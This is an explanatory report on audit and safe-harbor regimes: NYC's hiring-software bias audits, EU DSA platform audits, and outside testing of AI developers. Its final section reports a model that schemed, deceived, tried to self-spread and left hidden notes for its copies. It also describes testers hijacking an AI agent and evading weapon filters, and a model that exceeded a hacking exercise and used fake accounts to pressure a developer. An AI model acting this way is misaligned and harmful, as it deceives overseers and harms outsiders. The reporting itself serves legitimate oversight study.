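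Several states have since passed their own versions. Utah's 2021 law also gives companies a defense, but not if they knew about the threat that led to the breach and didn't act within a reasonable time. Connecticut's law, from the same year, protects companies only from punitive damages, the extra sums courts add to punish bad conduct. A 2025 Texas law gives the same protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Under the Connecticut and Texas laws, a careless company still has to compensate its victims.

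None of these laws requires an outsider to approve a company's security program in advance. A judge or jury examines the program only after a breach, when the company has a strong incentive to present it well. The lack of advance approval also makes the laws hard to evaluate, because nobody has a list of protected companies to compare with unprotected ones.

Ohio's safe harbor would be hard to evaluate by comparing breaches there before and after 2018 with those in similar states, because a company in Ohio may hold data on people across the country and face lawsuits elsewhere. Reported breaches are also an unreliable measure of security, since a company with better monitoring may discover and report more of them. The similar defenses in Colorado's and Texas's AI laws would be just as hard to evaluate.

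### What separates the better results from the worse

Some of the contrast between the regimes comes from how researchers studied them. Toffel and Short followed the same facilities over time, so they could detect improvement. Reyes and Edelman mainly compared certified products with uncertified ones at a single point in time, so they could have missed improvements in products that started out worse. Of the three, only the pollution study tests whether a program changed conduct, while the privacy studies are better evidence on whether a certificate identifies a safer product.

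The EPA's policy also differs from the privacy programs in requiring a company to admit a specific violation to qualify, which probably matters. Toffel and Short argue that a signal of good conduct is reliable only if faking it is too burdensome for badly run companies. Adopting a code of conduct is almost no burden, but admitting a violation may lead to inspections. Even so, some facilities with poor records admitted violations without clearly improving, so an admission alone doesn't prove that a company has changed.

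The company must then repair the violation by a deadline. An inspector can check whether a missing filter has been installed much more easily than whether a company takes compliance seriously. The repair also does some good even if the company learns nothing else. TRUSTe's handling of complaints shows what can happen when a certifier doesn't have to demand repairs.

Finally, the EPA kept inspecting. Companies have more reason to disclose violations if they expect to get caught. Toffel and Short cite earlier research that found facilities were more likely to disclose after heavier scrutiny, though other research found no such link. The agency's current "compliance first" policy could weaken this pressure because it relies more on companies auditing themselves. Some critics expect it to make enforcement too lenient, according to Crowell & Moring's *Aligning With EPA's Compliance First Enforcement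 Policy*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *How EPA's Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, doesn't see a complete retreat from enforcement.

Nobody has varied these three features separately, so the evidence can't show which matters most. Even together, they produced no clear improvement at facilities with poor records, the ones regulators most need to change.

Among AI laws, California's SB 813 most resembles the children's privacy programs, because a state agency will approve private auditors for developers to hire. Those auditors will have a harder job than COPPA's certifiers did, because testing whether an app sends a child's location is easier than judging whether a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous, and that advice may change with the wording of the question. The Texas defense for companies that discover their own violations is closer to the EPA's policy.

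Repeating Toffel and Short's study for AI would require reports of harm from companies that seek legal protection and from similar companies that don't. Their pollution study was possible because facilities above a certain size have to report toxic releases whether or not they use the EPA's policy. There are too few frontier developers for a matched comparison. Enough employers use hiring software, but researchers would need figures on harm from all of them, including those that were never audited.

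## What happened when New York City required bias audits of hiring software?

New York City's bias-audit law has produced few public audits and no clear evidence that hiring has become fairer. Since July 5, 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that screen applicants with certain software to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the results. Many employers concluded that the law didn't apply to them, and the city seldom checked. An employer that published a poor result could keep using the software.

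### Which tools count and what the auditor measures

Hiring software can discriminate without anyone intending it to. The journalist Hilke Schellmann describes a tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in late 2021, covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight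 than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people reached on other grounds.

Two employers can therefore use the same product and have different duties. An employer that ranks applicants only by the software's score needs an audit, but one that gives the score 30 percent of the weight and an interview 40 percent does not, even if the score often decides who gets the job.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women for interviews. The selection rates are 40 percent and 30 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. That is below the usual warning level of four-fifths, or 0.8, a rule of thumb rather than the legal test for discrimination. Selecting three more women would have raised the ratio to 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such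 as Black women, but doesn't have to examine age or disability.

The city sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose software scores 0.75 can comply as fully as one whose software scores 1.0.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Local Law 144* that the median test cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, which sells audits under the law.

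The employer must post a summary of its latest audit on its website and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The Rules of the City of New York set the fine at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each later one. Violations accrue daily, so an employer that ignored the law for a year could in theory owe about half a million dollars.

### Searching for the audits

Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, could report results from only five companies. For a more systematic search that fall, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might.

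The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit. Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

An employer with no visible audit may be breaking the law, or it may not use hiring software, may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or may have posted the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

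The reports were little help to applicants who did find them, because none explained the figures well enough for someone to decide whether to apply. An applicant who objected to the software might have had no alternative anyway, since employers don't have to offer a human review unless another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability.

Few published results were worrying, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists. Some said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, as Wright and colleagues recount, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors have a commercial interest in describing bias as common, but they had also seen results that the public had not.

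### How auditors got their data

Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, but the companies that sell hiring software often hold the data auditors need. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some vendors resisted sharing it and that confidentiality agreements made it harder to obtain. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor.

The rules also left auditors considerable freedom in choosing data. One auditor said a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race and sex from their names, although the rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the population is. Ratios calculated in these ways can look acceptable without reflecting the people who actually applied.

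*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* by Cen and Alur (2024) also notes that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. If the software ranked men and women similarly but recruiters used its rankings in a way that excluded more women, an audit of the software alone would miss the disparity.

### What the published reports leave out

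For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

| What the researchers found | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| No date for when the employer began using the tool | 86% |
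| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% |
| No clear job or position | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

A ratio above 1 should be impossible under the law's formula, which divides every group's rate by the highest group's rate. When one appeared, the auditor had usually divided by a different group's rate.

The last row is consistent with the earlier finding that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, because one audit can report many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 percent. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Some may reflect small numbers of applicants, although auditors can leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This exclusion often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

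Missing data on race and sex could change many of the ratios. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 100 people whose sex nobody recorded. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would be 45 out of 250, or 18 percent, and the ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.45. If the tool selected them all instead, the ratio would rise to 1.45. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure was 28 percent.

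Three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, but not necessarily that employer's own applicants. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers set different cutoff scores. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some results. Pooling may be the only way to get enough data for a small employer, but an applicant reading the report usually can't tell how much of the data came from that employer.

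Another 16 percent of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little real data. In some of these audits, the auditor had created applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results couldn't show whether the tool treated real applicants fairly.

Some companies still presented the audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. This resembles the audit-washing that Goodman and Trehu predicted in 2022.

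### What the state found when it checked the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The fullest public account outside the Comptroller's office may be Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They wrote it for DCI Consulting Group, which performs Local Law 144 audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

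The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors later reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. This comparison checks the department's review. It doesn't show how often bias audits wrongly pass software, because the audits have no pass mark and one company could account for several of the 17 potential violations.

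The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither set of reviewers examined the employers most likely to be ignoring the law altogether.

DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office about potential violations, but it used neither, according to DLA Piper. It relied mainly on complaints, but when state auditors called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring software, 75 percent of their calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

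Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council in June 2025 that her agency hadn't received many complaints. Her testimony also helps explain the weak enforcement. She said the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and would continue an "education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but it had seldom looked for them. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including those to handle complaints better and review published audits more closely. It declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

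### A more aggressive agency in 2026

After Zohran Mamdani became mayor, DCWP got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess how they complied with the rules DCWP enforces. By November, the agency had more money, more staff and a new research division for complex investigations, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale advised clients to list their automated hiring tools.

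These changes address some of the weaknesses that the Comptroller found, but they haven't yet led to a known penalty under Local Law 144. An August article by Cunningham and Witt (2026) covered three important developments in employment AI, and the one from New York was still the Comptroller's audit. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which could supply evidence that the published audits lack.

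### Did employers or vendors change their tools?

Some employers changed how they hire, but nobody has shown that their tools became less biased. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Any bias in the software no longer affects those jobs, but the people who replaced it may be more or less biased, and the law doesn't require an audit of their decisions.

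Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had persuaded clients to document their systems and discuss how they used AI. These auditors often sold advice on those subjects, so they had reason to see progress. Better documentation might eventually lead to fairer tools, but it doesn't by itself change who gets hired.

The published audits are not enough to determine whether the requirement reduced harm. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and without version numbers, readers couldn't tell whether a vendor had changed its tool. If an impact ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the cause might be a better tool, different applicants or a different choice of data.

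### The risk of publishing a poor ratio

Publishing a ratio of 0.75 can help someone sue the employer. The figure doesn't prove discrimination, but rejected applicants and their lawyers can use it to identify possible discrimination, and the lawsuit against Workday shows that applicants do sue over screening software. Local Law 144 doesn't protect employers from such lawsuits in exchange for publishing the ratio.

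Hiding an audit was much cheaper than publishing one that led to a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year. An employer with a 1 percent chance of receiving that fine would have an expected cost of $5,475. A federal discrimination case could easily cost more. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle one about software that rejected older applicants. Wright and colleagues suggest that some lawyers may have advised clients that breaking the city's law was safer than publishing the audit.

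They found one employer that had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and removed it before their search began. The employer may have removed it because it had stopped using the tool. Together with the auditors' accounts of clients who paid for audits and withheld them, the case suggests that legal risk discourages some employers from publishing. It doesn't stop all of them, since more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected included a ratio below 0.8, but nobody knows how many worse results employers kept private.

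Under New York City's law, an employer that publishes a poor ratio takes on legal risk but gets no credit from the city for fixing the tool. The law could have given employers a reason to act on a poor result, as California's employment rules do by letting courts consider how an employer responded to its bias tests.

### Was the law or its enforcement at fault?

Better enforcement would have fixed some of these problems. DCWP could have demanded missing audits from employers that admitted using covered tools, rejected audits by people who weren't independent, and checked whether employers renewed their audits each year. Wright and colleagues thought the law didn't let DCWP investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it did. If the Comptroller's auditors are right, the agency chose to wait for complaints from applicants who often couldn't know that software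 had rejected them.

But even perfect enforcement wouldn't have made an employer fix a tool with a ratio of 0.75, or reached the many employers that give their software slightly less weight than the rules require for coverage. According to Groves and colleagues, software vendors and large employers had lobbied for narrower definitions, and the "substantially assist" test sharply reduced the number of employers covered. Enforcement was also harder because there was no central register of tools or audits, so DCWP had no list of employers to check.

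Poor enforcement therefore explains much of the bad auditing among employers that accepted that the law applied to them. The law's design better explains why so few employers accepted this, and why they didn't have to fix a tool that got a bad result. Levine's agency can do more about enforcement than about the law's design, although it could probably broaden the definition of a covered tool by amending its own rules. Requiring employers to fix or abandon biased tools would almost certainly take a new law.

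## What have the European Union's mandatory platform audits found?

Auditors of Europe's largest online platforms have found many procedural failures, such as not telling users how to appeal a decision, but they have rarely examined whether the platforms' algorithms harm people. They also gave no opinion on many of the duties that regulators were already investigating, which leaves few audit conclusions to compare with the regulators' own.

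### What Article 37 requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 37 requires each of them to hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year. The audit covers far more than New York City's bias audits, from simple duties, such as publishing a point of contact, to very broad ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" like the spread of illegal content or harm to children.

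The auditor rates compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timeframe, according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The platform then has a month to prepare a response, which it must publish. It can refuse a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken.

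These audits are relevant to AI because the DSA's duties cover the algorithms that choose what people see and help decide which posts to remove. They increasingly cover chatbots too. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). Designated services must be audited (Rijo, *Explaining VLOP*, 2026). The first audits became public about 19 months after designation, so ChatGPT's may not appear until early 2028.

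Platforms already subject to audits have started to report on chatbots. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that Google's latest risk assessment includes people using AI while thinking about suicide and people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X, which is under investigation over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok, mostly described such images as a risk from AI content made elsewhere.

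### The opinions so far

Nineteen services published audits in late 2024 and 23 did so in late 2025. The third round was still incomplete on December 1, 2026. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). The fullest count of the audit opinions comes from KPMG, itself one of the main auditors, in *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

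| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinion is not very informative, because a negative opinion on one duty makes the whole audit negative. X's overall opinion in 2025 was negative even though its auditor, the accounting firm BDO, gave no negative opinion on any duty. BDO explained that it could not reach a conclusion on ten of them. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position, but their auditor gave no overall opinion.

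The negative share of opinions on individual duties almost halved, which looks more encouraging, but these percentages leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor gives 20 negative opinions on 100 duties one year and declines to judge ten of those 20 the next, the negative share falls from 20 percent to 11 percent (10 out of 90) without any change by the platform. The mix of services also changed between the two rounds.

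Some of the improvement is probably real. Negative opinions fell from 26 percent to 5 percent on whether platforms give users clear reasons for removing or restricting their posts. KPMG also found that platforms had added contact points and support for more languages, often midway through the audit year. But negative opinions rose from 15 percent to 43 percent on whether platforms promptly tell people what happened to their reports of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. That increase could mean worse service or stricter auditing.

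Auditors issued no negative opinions on recommendation algorithms in 2025, but the duties specific to these algorithms are modest. A platform must explain the main factors its algorithm uses, let users change any options it offers, and provide at least one feed that isn't based on profiling them. A platform could comply and still recommend self-harm videos to a teenager. The broader duties on systemic risk cover that danger, and auditors were much less satisfied with how platforms met them. On identifying and assessing systemic risks, 32 percent of services received a positive opinion, and for 18 percent the auditor reached no conclusion.

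### What auditors used as evidence

Auditors mostly reviewed documents and internal procedures, though they also ran some direct tests. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) compares this to financial auditing, in which an auditor examines how a bank monitors suspicious transactions instead of checking each one. The approach is reasonable for a service that handles millions of posts. But financial auditors have had decades to develop common standards, while platforms still used different formats and measures.

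The first-round auditors generally didn't set their own standards. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the reports and found that EY had copied the legal text as its criteria for Facebook and added Facebook's own definitions of vague terms. EY's contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation. So where the law requires Facebook to act "promptly", Facebook largely decided what "promptly" meant. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* shows the effect across eight platforms. All eight passed the audit of their duty to let influencers label advertising, although their auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and tested it with different rigor.

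Auditors were even more cautious about algorithms. EY inspected YouTube's documentation and code and confirmed that the main factors in the recommendation system matched YouTube's public description, but stated that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may have biases and may not work as intended, which Holznagel considers a reason to test them.

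Auditors also depended on platforms to tell them which duties had come up in practice. In *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (BDO, 2025), 14 duties had "no occurrences" in about ten months, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures for those duties. One of them was the duty to suspend users who frequently post plainly illegal content. It would be surprising if a platform as large as X had no such users.

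FTI Consulting, which audited X in 2024, did more testing and found more problems. It ran readability tests on X's terms and found that a reporting tool worked worldwide, although X had described it as available only in the EU. FTI's *Independent Audit* (2024) reports that accounts with many followers or "verified" status appeared to get different treatment when X enforced its rules. FTI also said it lacked the evidence to judge whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and fairly. X may have had more faults than other platforms, but FTI's work shows that auditors could do this kind of testing under the existing law.

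### Why auditors declined to conclude

Auditors most often declined to reach a conclusion because the Commission had an open investigation. In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG reached no conclusion on six of TikTok's. Both firms belong to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which advised auditors not to reach conclusions in many such cases because the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects that the auditors also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

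Article 37 allows an auditor to leave out something it was "unable to audit", provided it explains why. An investigation probably does not make an auditor unable to audit, because the auditor still has access to the platform's staff and data. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds no legal basis for leaving out duties that are under investigation. FTI gave opinions on such duties at X, so auditing them is evidently possible.

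BDO declined to judge ten duties at X, saying it hadn't obtained enough documentation of the reasons behind the Commission's proceedings. That explanation is especially weak for five of them, because the Commission had sent X its preliminary findings on those five in July 2024, before the audited period began. Confidentiality rules may have limited what X could share, though BDO doesn't mention this in its report.

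### Comparing the audits with the Commission's findings

A Commission decision works somewhat like a backcheck on an audit, because the Commission examines the same company and the same duty. By July 2026 the Commission had fined three companies under the DSA.

| Company and duty | Auditor's opinion | Commission's action |
|---|---|---|
| X: misleading checkmarks, advertising database, data for researchers | No conclusion (BDO, 2025) | Breach, €120 million fine |
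| AliExpress: systemic risks | No conclusion (KPMG, 2024) | Breach, €550 million fine |
| Temu: similar breaches | No audit published by December 2025 | Breach, €200 million fine |
| X: systemic risks | Negative on two duties (FTI, 2024), then no conclusion (BDO, 2025) | Investigation still open in December 2025 |

The Commission's decision against X on December 5, 2025, was the first under the DSA. The Commission objected that anyone could buy a blue checkmark without a proper identity check, which exposed users to impersonation scams, according to European Interest's *Digital Services Act*. It also found that X's database of advertisements didn't meet the law's requirements and that X had obstructed researchers who wanted public data. BDO, which had finished its audit about three months earlier, gave no opinion on any of these issues.

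The Commission does appear to have disagreed with an auditor about X's advertising database, where it found a breach. The table of contents of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) lists a claim about "the conclusions of the independent audit" among X's arguments on the database. BDO reached no conclusion on the database, so X was presumably relying on FTI's audit, probably because something in it was favorable.

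*EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) reports that AliExpress was fined for failing to assess and reduce the risk of unsafe and counterfeit goods, and that the fine covered conduct until at least June 2025. In 2024, KPMG had recommended that AliExpress adopt clearer policies on when to carry out extra risk assessments. The recommendation was relevant, but a reader of the audit could not have learned that AliExpress was seriously failing in its duty.

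Auditors and EU officials agree most clearly about Pornhub. FTI rated it non-compliant on protecting minors in both 2025 and 2026, and EU officials have also called on it to verify ages across the whole site. FTI's negative opinions on X's handling of systemic risks likewise matched the Commission's suspicions, though these are not findings. FTI was the auditor in both cases, so neither shows that a large accounting firm would have reached the same conclusion.

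These cases are too few and too unusual to show how often auditors wrongly pass a platform. The Commission investigates platforms it already suspects, and most auditors stop giving opinions once an investigation begins, which leaves few audit conclusions to compare with the Commission's later decisions. For the same reason, the audits gave the Commission little help with the breaches it has punished so far.

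### What happened to FTI's recommendations

FTI's 2024 audit found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but didn't produce it. FTI also criticized X for treating its policy of leaving some borderline posts up, but showing them to fewer people, only as a way to reduce risk. FTI wanted X to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risk.

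X refused to carry out the recommendations on systemic risk. Albert reports that X cited the open investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no opinion on the same duties, so the 2025 audit doesn't show whether X had fixed the problems. Of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

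Some EU audit rules require rotation to protect independence, so a change of auditor isn't suspicious in itself. Not every platform drops a critical auditor, either. FTI audited Pornhub again in 2026 and rejected the company's argument that site-wide age checks would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Pornhub still refused to introduce the checks, and only the Commission can order a change, even if an auditor gives a negative opinion every year.

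### Effects on users

Nobody has shown that the audits made users safer. Scott and Jahangir point out that the audit reports cover compliance with the DSA, not user safety. The civil liberties group Liberties compared the platforms' own risk reports from 2024 and 2025 and found no meaningful change in how they described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. That comparison tests what companies wrote after the first audits, not what users experienced.

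Users may have benefited from smaller changes, such as clearer explanations when a platform removes a post. Even for these changes, it is unclear how much the audits contributed, because platforms were also responding to Commission investigations and new guidance. KPMG found limited evidence that platforms' corrections to how they handle reports of illegal content would last.

The audits have at least made some company rules public. According to Facebook's first audit, a user had to break the rules seven times in a year before Facebook counted the violations as "frequent", and the resulting block lasted 24 hours. Regulators and campaigners can now argue that this policy is too lenient.

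### Does a favorable opinion protect the platform?

Passing an audit does not give a platform immunity under the DSA. The Commission makes its own findings and can impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. It can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, so a platform might use a favorable audit opinion to argue that it had been careful. X relied on its audit, but the Commission still found it in breach and fined it.

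An unfavorable opinion doesn't bring an automatic penalty either. X could legally refuse FTI's recommendations if it explained why, which it did partly by citing the Commission's investigation. BDO then cited the same investigation as its reason for not reaching a conclusion. Until the Commission decided, X had accepted no recommendations and no auditor was pressing it to change.

The audits' effect on private lawsuits is unknown. Peers notes that EU case law hasn't yet settled whether individuals can sue platforms for breaking the DSA. If they can, a platform will probably offer its audits as evidence of care, and plaintiffs can cite every duty on which the auditor declined to give an opinion. Suing the auditor would be harder, since BDO disclaims responsibility to anyone except X in its report on the company.

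## Have outside tests changed what AI developers do?

Outside tests have led AI developers to fix particular faults, once within one working day. There is much less evidence that the tests have changed bigger decisions, such as when to release a model or how quickly to build the next one. In several cases the developer already knew about the problem, and outsiders have seldom gone back to check whether a fix worked.

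### The retest of face-analysis software

One of the few proper retests is now eight years old. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. The software classifies a person as male or female from a photograph. They used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men but many with darker-skinned women, and the study named the companies.

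Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added similar software from Amazon and Kairos to the test.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
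| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Without earlier error rates for Amazon and Kairos, it is hard to say what caused the named companies' improvement. Perhaps the whole industry was getting better, and Amazon and Kairos had started further behind. That is hard to believe of Amazon, because if its error rate had halved, as IBM's did, it would have started at about 63 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin. Kairos would have started at 45 percent, which is very high but possible. The named companies therefore probably improved for some reason that Amazon didn't share, and bad publicity is the obvious candidate. A large research budget would not explain the difference, since Amazon had one too.

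The retest used the same photographs as the first test, so the companies could have tuned their software to those photographs. IBM's own test shows why an outside retest is useful. IBM tested its new version on a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. Different photographs and settings may account for some of the gap.

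Amazon disputed the 2019 results, arguing that the researchers had used an outdated version of its software and that classifying faces by sex is a different task from matching them to identities. Neither study measured harm, so the comparison is evidence that developers respond to publicity, but only indirect evidence that their response helps people.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised the company not to deploy it, even for its own staff. The model often schemed and deceived when doing so would help it reach a goal. It tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed.

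Anthropic released a later version in May 2025 and published Apollo's advice in the model's system card, the document that describes its safety tests. Apollo's advice may not have prompted the changes, because Anthropic wrote that its own tests had already found similar behavior. Anthropic attributed the behavior to the model's excessive obedience to harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before customers use it. Apollo had received the model before Anthropic finished training it to resist such instructions.

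Anthropic would therefore probably have made the repair anyway. Developers also test many intermediate versions that they never intend to sell, so the advice may not have stopped any release. The warning did show the public how badly an unfinished model could behave. But Apollo did not formally assess the version that Anthropic released, so readers had only Anthropic's word that the repair had worked.

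### Flaws that government testers found

There is better evidence that tests by the government institutes led developers to fix problems. Brundage and colleagues mention these fixes in general terms, and the companies gave the details in their own accounts in September 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws because other protections would block them. The testers then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI model, and took control of the agent's session about half the time. An attacker could have impersonated the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

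The engineers dismissed the flaw at first, which is good evidence that the testers made a difference. A company that has looked at a flaw and dismissed it is unlikely to fix it soon without new information. Someone else might have found the same attack later, but that person might have been a criminal.

The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports, which led OpenAI to make engineering changes and retrain its filters. Both institutes also attacked the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with weapons. One method disguised harmful requests so well that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic was already improving these filters, so the testers may mainly have changed which weaknesses it worked on first.

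Security flaws are easier to act on than most audit findings because a tester can demonstrate the attack, and engineers can reproduce it and check whether it still works after the repair. Nobody has an equally simple way to check whether a model would deceive its developer.

### Tests that harmed outsiders

In 2026 some outside tests themselves caused harm. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer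 to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The institute reported the incident on August 4 and no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. Anthropic had disclosed three similar incidents on July 30, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because an evaluation company had misconfigured a test that was supposed to be offline.

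On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes in response to both sets of incidents. The company blamed poor operational security and two tendencies in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so its own tests had already found them. It announced these further measures only after its models had affected strangers and the public knew about it.

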